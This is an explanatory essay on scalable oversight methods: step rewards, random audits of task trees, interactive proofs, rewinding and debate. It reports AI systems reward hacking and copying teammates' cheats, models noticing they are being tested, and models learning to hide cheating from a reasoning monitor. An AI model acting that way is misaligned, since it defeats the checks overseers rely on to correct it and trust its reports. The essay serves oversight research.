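Jia and colleagues show that it is enough for the data to cover the individual steps, though it had seemed necessary to cover whole solutions. Covering whole solutions is hard because small changes multiply. If a new version of the model is twice as likely to take each of 20 steps, it is about a million times as likely to write that exact solution, which the old data will hardly ever contain. But by the formula, keeping the same guarantee with ten times as many steps could still take 1,000 times as many scored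 solutions.

For scalable oversight, the main difficulty is the assumption about the totals. The theorem requires a correct score for each whole output, but getting one takes over 12 hours for a novel, and nobody can give one for some expert reports. The theorem also defines the total as the sum of the scores the steps deserve, so the face-mask solution should lose points. A program that checks only the final answer would give it full marks. The theorem therefore gives developers no reason to expect that rewarding only final answers will produce sound steps.

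Jia and colleagues also prove that a step's "advantage" can serve as its reward. The advantage is how much the step improves the expected result over what the model would achieve on average from the same point. Developers can estimate it without human labels by having a model finish the solution many times from that step. Rewarding a step because success is likely after it can lead to worse results, since success may have been just as likely before it. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes several ways to label steps automatically, including sampled continuations and tree search. It takes its own labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language.

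Companies publish little about how they train their leading models, so any account of current practice is incomplete. Jia and colleagues cite the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, as an example of learning directly from outcomes, and the newer method that Lambert describes also bases its reward on checkable answers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that reward models for single steps typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections used in the experiments above, and did worse than language models asked to criticize a solution step by step. Outcome rewards seem to have become the usual choice where a program can check the answer, but task decomposition is meant for work that no program can check.

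A model's written steps may also not be what produced its answer. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that nobody can verify that a model's written reasoning was necessary for its conclusion. If the steps didn't produce the answer, good marks for them reward the explanation and not the process the model actually used. A task tree is better in this respect. The model that wrote the final book summary in 2021 had only the summaries below it to work from, so they did shape the result.

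### How much harm can escape before training corrects it

If auditors check one node in 22, an average of 21 bad nodes pass unchecked before they catch the first one. This average is the same whether bad nodes are common or rare, though rare ones take longer to accumulate. The chance that the first hundred all pass unchecked is about 1%. Even after an auditor catches one, the model will produce more bad nodes until the developers have retrained it.

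Whether this is acceptable depends on what each bad node can do. Paul Christiano's essay *Low stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The system must be unable to corrupt its own training or take control from people before retraining changes its behaviour. If these conditions hold, developers don't have to foresee every strange situation. The system may do badly on new cases, but it learns from them and the damage in the meantime is small.

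Christiano also states the condition mathematically. Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *k* the number of decisions the system makes before training catches up, and *T* the total number of decisions. Compared with a system that always does what people want, the total loss should be no more than roughly

ρ × k × √T,

which is an average of ρ*k*/√*T* per decision. With ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, the average is 0.1 over 10,000 decisions and 0.01 over a million. Auditing fewer nodes makes learning slower, so it has much the same effect as raising *k*. If one decision can cause a catastrophe, ρ is so large that the limit means nothing.

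Mathematicians can prove such a bound only for learning problems simpler than training a neural network, and Christiano relies on a less formal argument that something similar should hold. He also assumes that developers can reward the right thing, meaning here that auditors recognize bad work when they see it. He warns that otherwise a long series of small changes that nobody understands can go badly wrong, even if no single decision matters much.

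A book summary easily meets the condition. A medical report might not, because one unaudited node with the wrong dose could kill a patient. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out an argument that a particular AI system would be safe to use, and that argument depends on the same condition. The paper says the argument fails in high-stakes settings, because developers can no longer rely on training during use to correct the system, and that the condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. It suggests applying similar methods to the actions a system proposes, before the system carries them out. For a task tree, this could mean that nobody acts on a report until the audit is finished. That protects against the errors the audit finds, but an audit of ten nodes would still miss a single fatal error among 220 nodes 95% of the time.

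The assumption of low stakes is now slightly harder to rely on for current models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment causes catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It said it had become more uncertain after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

### When a model can tell that someone is checking

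Audited nodes are useful for training only if they resemble the unaudited ones. Within a single job, drawing the sample after commitment ensures this, because a node's input can't depend on a draw that hasn't happened yet. But developers may audit only some kinds of job, such as work on a standard set of test books, and never check what the model does for customers.

Even an unreliable clue to which nodes will be audited can make the audits less effective. Suppose that 22 of the 220 nodes share a recognizable feature, and that eight of the ten audits fall on them. The other two audits are spread over the remaining 198 nodes, so each of those has a 1 in 99 chance of selection. The penalty needed to deter careless work on those nodes rises from 21 to 98 times the gain, and the noise factor in the sampled reward also rises to 98.

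Current models often notice when they are in a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic explaining why it withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests used invented scenarios in which the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for a financial crime. In all three, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic didn't trust that it would behave the same way in a real situation. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned this suspicion significantly more often than earlier models. The model's internal activity also appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

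A model can recognize a murder plot as a test much more easily than it can a request to summarize two pages of a novel. These findings therefore count mainly against staged tests, and they give developers a reason to audit real work instead. Christiano's argument already requires such audits, because it relies on the system continuing to learn from the decisions it makes in practice. If developers audit only during training, a model that can tell training from use could learn to be careful only in training, and penalties given there would not correct its behaviour afterwards.

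### Rejected work that other agents can still see

When auditors reject a bad result, it can be a mistake to leave it where other copies of the model can read it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows why, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, and one of the problem's tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code specially to pass a test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

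When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid then kept the cheat the same but added a note to the shared record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the cheater had been penalized. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Reading about a colleague's punishment would probably deter a person more.

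In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats, 34% cheated too. Among agents that saw no cheat, the rate was 6% in one condition and 44% when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, so it isn't clear how much of the 34% came from seeing the rejected cheat. The experiment with the reversed acceptance is better evidence, since its rate of 68% is well above both of those figures.

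Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why removing or reversing it reduced copying. Agents also learn from the cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution passes, and they still know how when the cheat is labeled "rejected".

Agents could keep cheating after the example was gone. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved to a new problem in the same conversation, with nothing from teammates to read, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had never seen one. The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where each could read the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents helped, but mainly before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning,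 20% of agents cheated if the example had no label, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

The results vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments on rejection mostly used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. All the tasks were programming problems that no agent could pass honestly, which is a stronger temptation to cheat than most nodes in a task tree present. For example, a node that summarizes a passage has no faulty test to get around.

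Still, nodes in a task tree often use one another's results. The book summarizer worked from earlier summaries as well as the current text, so a bad pattern in one summary could influence the next. Commitment makes this harder to prevent, because every later node has already used the earlier results by the time auditors draw their sample. If the auditors reject a summary, the developers have to replace it and redo the nodes that used it. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and notes that nobody has yet tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record stops them from spreading.

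The agents in these experiments were already trained, and the rejections did not change them. Developers could use the rejections as rewards in further training, but this can go wrong too. Vaid describes a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read models' reasoning to detect cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained hard against it, the models kept cheating but stopped revealing their intention in their reasoning. According to other work that Vaid cites, models can learn to hide their intention even when training penalizes only their final actions.

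## When a random sample is enough to trust the whole answer

Audits can make a worker more careful and can help train a model, but someone who has to act on a finished report needs to know whether its conclusion is true. Checking a random sample of the intermediate results can sometimes show this, without penalties and even if the model that wrote the report was trying to deceive its readers. But this works only if the conclusion would stay the same when a small share of those results are wrong, and many tasks don't meet that condition.

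### Prover, verifier and oracle

In computer science, an interactive proof lets a weak party, the verifier, check a claim by questioning a more powerful party, the prover. The prover claims that a computation has a certain result, and the verifier decides whether to accept the claim while doing far less work than the computation took. The verifier accepts a true claim from an honest prover and has only a small chance, such as one in three, of accepting a false claim, whatever the prover does. In scalable oversight, the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a person or a simpler program.

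Some steps of the work may need human judgment, such as deciding whether a clause in a contract is fair. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) treats human judgment as an oracle, meaning that the verifier can ask a person about the clause but can't compute what the person will say. In the paper's example, a model writes a long legal contract. Having an expert read the whole contract would be too expensive for a single training label, so the verifier should ask the expert as few questions as possible. In a task tree, each of these questions is a local check of one node.

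The theory lets an honest prover consult the oracle as often as it needs. No model can ask a person thousands of questions for every report, so in practice the model would have to predict people's answers. The verifier would then compare some of these predictions with real answers.

### Why a false conclusion needs many wrong nodes

Chen and colleagues call a computation robust if its output stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. Let ε be the largest share of wrong answers the computation can tolerate. Suppose a model has committed to a result for every node, and the verifier knows that the final answer follows from those results.

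1. If no more than a share ε of the results were wrong, the final answer would still be true, because the computation is robust.
2. If the final answer is false, then more than a share ε of the results must be wrong.
3. The verifier draws a node at random and asks the oracle about it. The chance of drawing a wrong result is more than ε.
4. After *m* such checks, the chance of having missed every wrong result is less than (1 − ε)^*m*.

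If ε is 5%, then 22 checks are enough to bring this chance below one in three, since 0.95^22 is about 0.32. The number of checks needed is roughly proportional to 1/ε.

| Share of wrong nodes the answer survives (ε) | Checks for at most a 1 in 3 chance of missing a false answer | Checks for 1 in 100 | Checks for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 21 | 62 |
| 5% | 22 | 90 | 270 |
| 1% | 110 | 459 | 1,375 |

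As with audits, the number of checks for a given ε doesn't depend on the size of the tree, but the assumption becomes more demanding as the tree grows. With 220 million nodes, an ε of 5% means assuming that the answer would still be right despite 11 million mistakes. If the answer is sure to be right only with at most ten mistakes, however large the tree is, ε shrinks as the tree grows, and the number of checks rises in proportion to the number of nodes.

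The one-in-three chance that a false answer passes is different from the chance that an accepted answer is false. If half of a model's answers are false and all the true ones pass, about a quarter of the accepted answers will be false after 22 checks each, and about 1% after 90 checks each.

The way Chen and colleagues count mistakes fits a task tree well. A result is wrong only if it differs from the oracle's answer for the input that node actually received. If the summary of one passage wrongly reports that a character has died, and ten later summaries faithfully repeat it, only one of the eleven nodes is wrong, and a local check would find the same one. But the final answer then has to stay correct despite everything that follows from the mistake, so a computation in which errors spread easily is unlikely to be robust.

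### Checking that the conclusion follows

A model could give a correct result at every node and then state a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. It could also replace a node's question with an easier one whose true answer supports its conclusion. Asking the oracle about random nodes wouldn't reveal either problem, so the verifier must also confirm that the questions are the right ones and that the results lead to the stated conclusion.

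When a program can do the combining, the verifier can use cryptography to check that step without running the program again. In one of Chen and colleagues' methods, the prover uses hashes to commit to the full list of questions and answers, as contractors do in outsourced computing. It then gives a short proof that a list matching the commitment leads to the claimed result. The verifier opens about 1/ε random entries and checks their answers with the oracle. Chen and colleagues also give a version that needs no cryptography, but the verifier's work in that version still grows with the size of the computation.

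In the book project, combining results required judgment. The root is only one of about 220 nodes, but if its summary is false, the final answer is false even when every other node is perfect. By the strict definition, then, the book tree isn't robust at all. A reviewer could instead check all 24 or so composition tasks and sample only the passages. Checking those tasks and 22 passages, at four minutes each, would take about three hours, compared with over 12 hours to read the book. This would be enough if the book summary would still be accurate despite mistakes in 5% of the passages.

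### When one node decides the answer

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses the example of a conference organizer who checks a schedule for conflicts. One double-booked room is a conflict, even if every other entry is fine. Finding it through random checks is as hard as catching a single bad node in an audit. If one of 220 requirements is violated, it takes 147 random checks to have a two-thirds chance of finding it.

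*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2025) proves that no cleverer way of questioning the prover avoids this in general. The idea is to compare two worlds that differ only in how the oracle answers one question, using a computation whose result depends on that answer. The prover's claim about the result is true in one world and false in the other. In the world where it is false, a dishonest prover can send exactly the messages that an honest prover would send in the other world. A verifier who asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does will probably not ask the decisive one, so will see the same thing in both worlds and accept the claim in both. The paper also shows that it doesn't help to question the prover over many rounds, or to assume that a dishonest prover has limited computing power.

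Their proof uses an oracle that answers at random, so no answer gives any information about another. People's judgments are more regular. The theorem rules out a method that works for every possible oracle, but not one that exploits some pattern in the answers. Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle's answers follow a sufficiently simple polynomial, the verifier needs to ask only one question, even when the computation isn't robust, but nobody has such a polynomial for judgments like whether a contract clause is fair.

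### How mathematical proofs avoid the problem

Sudan's *Probabilistically Checkable Proofs* (2009) points out that a false proof may contain just one well-hidden error, like the "proofs" that 1 = 2, so checking one random step out of *n* may catch it with a probability of only 1/*n*. The probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) theorem shows that any formal proof can be rewritten so that a reader needs to look at only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the reader will notice with a probability that doesn't shrink as proofs get longer.

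These proofs use polynomials to spread an error across a redundant encoding. Repeating each step many times would not be enough, because a prover could still hide one bad step among the others. Suppose the intermediate results are 220 numbers. Exactly one polynomial of degree below 220 takes those values at the points 1 to 220, and the prover writes down its values at 22,000 points. Two different polynomials of this degree can agree at no more than 219 points, so changing a single result changes at least 21,781 of the 22,000 values, or 99%. The rules that connect one step to the next also become equations about the polynomial, so a broken rule shows up at almost every point.

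This works only if each rule can be written as an equation, and there is no equation for human judgment. If a model falsely records that people would find clause 12 fair, it can encode the false list as consistently as the true one, and the conclusion will follow from it. Thousands of other values in the encoding change too, but they don't correspond to questions a person could answer, so the only way to discover the lie is to ask a person about clause 12. Checking the encoding can confirm how the results fit together, but trusting the judgments themselves still requires a sample and a robust computation.

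Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, describe two other ways around the impossibility result. One is debate, in which two models argue against each other and at least one must be truthful. In the other, which they propose themselves, the oracle digitally signs every answer so that the prover can't make answers up. This suits cases where the oracle is a laboratory that signs its test results. If the oracle is human judgment, signatures would save the verifier work, but somebody would still have to answer and sign every question in the tree.

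### Rewinding a model instead of making it commit

Hashes can stop a model from changing its results once it knows the sample. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the fact that whoever runs an AI model can save its exact state and restore it later, which isn't possible with a human contractor.

Suppose a model has finished all the nodes of a tree. The verifier saves the model's state, asks for the result of node 37, restores the saved state and then asks about node 112. The model retains nothing from the first question, so it can't adjust its second answer to fit the first. The saved state determines how the model would answer every question, so it works as a commitment to all the results, even though the model never has to list them.

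The saved state has to include any random numbers the model uses. The model also must not have access to storage that the verifier doesn't restore. Otherwise, an agent could leave itself a note about node 37 in a file or message, and the guarantee would fail. This is a serious restriction because agents often need to write files and send messages. Only the party that controls the computer can rewind the model, so a customer who uses a model over the internet would have to rely on the company that runs it.

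With rewinding, the verifier needs to ask the oracle roughly 1/ε questions. After a one-time preparation, the rest of its work depends mainly on the length of the input and output, and very little on the size of the computation. The method uses no cryptography, so the guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage because AI is increasing scrutiny of the unproven assumptions behind cryptography.

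Producing a proof with rewinding was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as with Flock, a leading hash-based proof system, on an ordinary computation with no oracle. Part of the gain comes from removing the hashes, and part comes from giving a cheater only one attempt. Someone forging a hash-based proof can keep trying in private until the questions turn out to be easy. The protocol treats saving and restoring the prover's state as taking no work, but for a large model each restore means copying a lot of data.

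### Seventy-six questions instead of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicts a digit from only six pixels of an image. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections of six pixels from the same image and checked whether a majority of its predictions were a particular digit. They used 50 images, increased the number of predictions from 2^8 to 2^26, and set the chance of accepting a false result to about one in a trillion.

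| Guesses in the computation | Guesses the verifier checked (median) | Verifier's time, compared with running the computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 6,976 times as long |
| 65,536 | 76 | 46 times as long |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 1.2 times as long |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

The number of checks hardly changed because ε stayed at about 31%, and at that level roughly 76 checks are enough for such a small chance of error. The time comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because the researchers had computed the classifier's guesses in advance, and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If each answer took a person several minutes, only the number of questions would matter. For the largest computations, however, the prover needed about 60 times as long as just running them would have taken.

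Guan and colleagues used easy images, the first 50 for which the computation gave the right digit and ε was at least one in eight. An ε of 31% means that about 81% of the guesses were right, because 31% of them would have to change before the correct digit lost its majority. On random selections of pixels in general, the classifier is right only 59.4% of the time.

They also acknowledge that this task doesn't need a prover. The verifier can estimate the majority by tallying about 76 random guesses. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further, or when later questions depend on earlier answers. The experiment shows that the method works as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that useful tasks of that kind are robust.

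### Which tasks are robust

A random sample is often enough to check a conclusion about a total or an average. Suppose a model sorts 10,000 customer complaints by subject and reports that late delivery is the most common, with 40% of complaints, followed by billing with 25%. If its errors were billing complaints labeled as delivery, the ranking would be wrong only if the model had mislabeled at least 7.5% of all complaints. With that many errors, a check of 60 random complaints would find at least one of them 99% of the time.

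Conclusions that use "every" or "none" usually aren't robust. This makes Chen and colleagues' contract a doubtful example, because one badly drafted clause among 200 can ruin it. Guan and colleagues mention a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records to decide which laws the company has broken, and a single memo may determine the answer. A sample can still support the weaker conclusion that few clauses are bad, which doesn't require robustness. That may be all a developer needs for a training label, but it isn't enough for someone about to sign the contract.

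A verifier most needs the prover's help on tasks in which later questions depend on earlier answers. One wrong answer in such a task can misdirect all the later work, so these tasks seem less likely to be robust.

It may also be hard to determine ε. For the digits, the researchers could calculate it from the votes. For a report, one could change a random 5% of the intermediate results and see whether the conclusion holds. This is a reasonable test if the model's mistakes are scattered and unintentional. But the definition of robustness covers every possible set of wrong results, including the set a deceptive model would choose, which a random test is unlikely to try.

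Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many natural tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with accidental errors. If three people are each independently wrong 10% of the time, their majority answer is wrong 2.8% of the time.

Asking each question in three versions doesn't help much against a prover that lies about one decisive question. A tree of 220 questions then has 660 answers, and the prover has to falsify only two of them. That is 0.3% of the answers, compared with 0.45% without the extra versions. For a two-thirds chance of catching the lie, the verifier now has to check 279 answers instead of 147. The impossibility result leads us to expect this, since a general way to make computations robust would also be a general way to check them. Repeating only the decisive question would work,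 but a verifier who knows which question is decisive can ask it directly.

### When the checkers make mistakes

In Chen and colleagues' theory, the oracle's answers define what is correct. Zhang and colleagues allow for a human verifier who sometimes makes mistakes, and show that each additional check then makes a false claim less likely to pass but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. If a person wrongly rejects 2% of good results, a tree with no errors passes all of its checks 64% of the time when there are 22 checks, and only 16% of the time when there are 90.

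A model's own harmless mistakes cause the same problem. If the conclusion holds with up to 5% of the results wrong, and only 1% are wrong, the conclusion is true. But a verifier who rejects the whole tree after one bad result will still reject it in about 60% of audits with 90 checks. Checking more results and allowing a few failures works better. With 200 checks and up to three failures allowed, a tree with 5% of its results wrong passes less than 1% of the time, while a tree with 1% wrong passes 86% of the time.

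More checks and majority votes don't help when people make the same mistake. A model that has learned to predict human answers will repeat a common misconception, and a person who holds it will approve the result.

A robust computation can tolerate some of these errors, but they reduce how many others it can tolerate. Suppose ε is 5% and people are wrong about 3% of the questions in the tree. A false conclusion then requires only a little over 2% of the model's results to differ from what people would say. The verifier needs 55 checks instead of 22 to have the same chance of finding one of these differences. If people are wrong about 5% of the questions or more, the model may reach a false conclusion without giving any result they would disagree with, so no number of checks is enough.

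In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) examines the assumption that people are wrong about at most a share ε of questions, without anyone knowing which. He points out that this share depends on which questions are counted. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, but a model trained to win their approval might steer its work towards the other 1%. Developers can see which questions a trained model raises, so they could measure human error on those.

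Measuring how often people are wrong requires knowing the right answers, and a commenter on Irving's post objected that nobody knows them for many of the questions that matter. One response in the same discussion is to compare ordinary human answers with those of larger, more expert teams that have more time. Where the extra effort leads to better answers, the comparison gives a rough estimate of the error rate, though it misses any mistake that the experts also make.

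## Letting a second model point to the subtask worth checking

Random audits usually miss a single decisive error, such as a wrong summary of the chapter where the murderer confesses. A reviewer who knew where to look would need only one check, but can't know where to look without reading the book. A second AI model can read the whole book, compare it with the first model's summaries and name the node that looks wrong. The reviewer then checks that node locally.

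When the second model flags an error in a subtask, the person doesn't have to trust it, because checking that subtask shows whether the error is real. But when the second model flags nothing, that is reassuring only if it would have found and reported an error.

### From a whole book to one passage

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed turning this search into a contest. Two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One model's win is the other's loss, so each profits from exposing the other's mistakes. On the task tree of a detective novel, a debate could go like this:

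1. Alice, the model that wrote the summaries, commits to all of them. Her book summary says that the gardener killed the colonel. Bob, the second model, says it was the niece.
2. The book summary is based on three summaries, each covering about a third of the novel. Bob says the last of them is wrong.
3. That summary is based on six others. Bob objects to the fifth.
4. The fifth is based on ten passage summaries. Bob objects to the one for passage 187.
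5. The judge reads passage 187, about 450 words long, and finds the niece confessing. Alice's summary has the gardener confessing, so Bob wins.

At any level, Bob can instead say that the lower summaries are right but Alice combined them badly, and the judge then checks that composition task. Either way, the judge makes one local check instead of more than 200.

The judge sees only one path through the tree, but Bob chose it. If the objection he thought most likely to win fails, the others would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't judge the moves, but can count the score at the end and learn which player is probably stronger. The debate stays on one path because a debater who abandons an argument for a new one loses. If Bob says the first mistake in a thousand-page proof is in Lemma 23.8, and that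 lemma is correct, he can't then claim the mistake is in Lemma 23.9.

The same search works on much larger problems. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a trillion and gives a count for each half of the range. Bob says which half she has miscounted, she splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

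Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a classifier that saw six pixels of each image. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate in which the debater arguing for the wrong digit had to name it in advance. Without that requirement, accuracy was 74.4%. Commitment therefore matters in debate as well as in random audits. The experiment involved no language and no human judges.

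### What debate takes for granted

The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". At least one side must argue for the truth and be able to find the flaw in the other side's case. Irving and colleagues suggest using two copies of the same model, so that neither is too clever for the other. Both copies may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and the hope is that training makes honesty the winning strategy. Chen and colleagues doubt that these conditions are realistic, which is one reason they developed their method for checking a single untrusted model.

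Two copies of a model also tend to have the same blind spots. If both take a sarcastic confession literally, Bob raises no objection, so the judge never sees the passage.

For most errors in a book summary, however, equal ability is enough. Bob can compare each summary with its passage, which is laborious but not difficult. Debate works less well when the second model knows that something is wrong but can't find where.

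### A flaw that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

The simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but no known method can find them in a reasonable time. Alice claims that it has none. She picks a dividing point and splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor below the point and none above it. Bob knows that Alice is wrong, but he can't tell which claim to attack.

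Alice can defend each claim by splitting it again. Suppose that every split of a false claim produces one true claim and one false one, and that nobody can tell which is which. After ten rounds of splitting, her argument consists of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 small claims, exactly one of which is false, so each is 99.9% likely to be true. Bob can only point to one at random, so he catches Alice in one debate out of 1,024.

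Suppose instead that Alice is honest, all 1,024 claims are true, and a dishonest Bob insists there is a mistake somewhere. The judge sees almost the same thing in both debates: a long argument, an opponent who can't name a flaw, and a claim that turns out to be correct when checked. To have a 90% chance of finding a single false claim among the 1,024, the judge would have to check 922 of them. The second model was supposed to solve this problem with random audits.

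Barnes and Christiano don't think the prime factors example would fool anyone for long, because Bob could explain why factors are hard to find. The physics arguments were harder to dismiss. To build one, the dishonest debater picked a relevant-sounding claim that would support the wrong answer and had about an even chance of being false, then defended it in the same way. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they studied. Honest arguments could be just as unwieldy. One had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. Judges also often needed to be at least 99% sure about a single small claim to side with the honest debater.

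They concluded that people can trust a long argument only if a random search would expose its flaws, either because the argument isn't too long or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong. The same problem affects iterated amplification when a decomposition includes questions the model can't answer.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which Bob has an easier job. Alice, the prover, splits her answer into claims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps with that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she gains points in proportion to its size. If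 she was wrong, she loses points.

Suppose that Alice makes ten claims, that one of them is false, and that neither model knows which. Bob says that her conclusion is false and that each claim is 90% likely to be true. Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. If a person judges the claim straight away, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice gains nothing from the obfuscated argument, even though Bob never found the flaw. If all ten claims are true and she knows it, she gains 0.1 every time.

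A gain of 0.1 is small, and with 1,000 claims it would be only 0.001. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the individual claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. When all ten claims must be true, ρ is 10, and Bob can overturn the conclusion by being off by 0.1 on each. Suppose instead that Alice claims most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do. To deny this, Bob has to reject a quarter of the favourable studies, so he must be off by an average of 0.25 on each of those studies. So ρ is 4 regardless of the number of studies, and an honest Alice can expose a larger error.

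In the paper's software example, Alice writes code and supports it with tests. No single test proves much, but together they make it likely that the code works. If the code has a hidden fault that neither model can find, Bob can give low probabilities to her claims, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

The method still requires a good deal:

- Alice must be able to find a stable argument and answer every claim in it. If she can't, she loses even when she is right. Mathematical proofs are rarely stable, so the paper suggests leaving those to a program that checks proofs.
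- The guarantee covers average behaviour over many questions. The judge may still get a particular question wrong.
- Bob may need much more computing power than Alice. If each claim splits into *q* others, the bound on his work grows in proportion to *q* × 2^(3*q*), so going from three claims to ten multiplies it by about seven million. The book trees, which joined 10 to 13 passages at a time, would be too wide.

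The July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version, which defined stability incorrectly. The results are mathematical, and the paper leaves experiments with language models to future work.

### Weighting the claims by what depends on them

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler set of rules for the same kind of problem. Bob either shows that Alice's conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or draws one of her claims at random for further debate. He doesn't have to find the flaw or estimate probabilities.

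Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers on a question support her. If fewer than half actually do, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support must be wrong, so checking one of them at random will reveal an error at least a quarter of the time. But if she says that 50 out of 99 papers support her, a single mistake would change the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50. Under these rules, Alice loses for relying on such a narrow majority.

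When some claims matter more than others, Bob gives them different weights. He makes the sum of all the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that could overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If the weights sum to ρ and he draws a claim with probability proportional to its weight, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of drawing a false one whenever the conclusion is false.

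For example, suppose 66 of 99 papers support Alice, and her conclusion also requires that the measuring method they all used is valid. Overturning the majority takes 17 errors, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17. The claim about the method can overturn the conclusion by itself, so it gets a weight of 1. The sum is

1 + 66/17 ≈ 4.9.

Bob now checks the measuring method in about one in five draws, compared with one in 67 if all 67 claims had equal weight. Equal weights are good enough in the special case of Chen and colleagues' robust computations.

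The chances multiply from level to level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, one debate exposes a false conclusion with a probability of at least 1/4³, or 1 in 64, and 293 debates raise this to at least 99%. If every claim splits into 99 others, that is far fewer debates than the 970,299 claims at the bottom of the tree.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method has a guarantee for every individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method that can learn about human judgment only by asking people can do substantially better on the same argument. A second model that can predict what a person would say about a claim isn't bound by this limit. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models are good enough at spotting errors.

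### Whether debates and critiques help people

In the 2023 paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, judges evaluated debates about a source text. They had limited access to the text and relied on passages the debaters quoted, much as in the book example. The judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. Experiments in which judges had the same information as the debaters gave less consistent results.

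*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, with 507 human judgments across five experiments. People chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

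| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People who read a debate | 41.3% correct | 57.6% correct |
| People who questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people with weighted votes, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People clearly did better with debate than with a single adviser, though they still chose wrongly in more than four cases out of ten. The results for AI judges were mixed, and the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. These debates concerned single statements and ended without anyone checking a source, so they probably provide little evidence of how well people would do with a task tree, where the last step is a local check.

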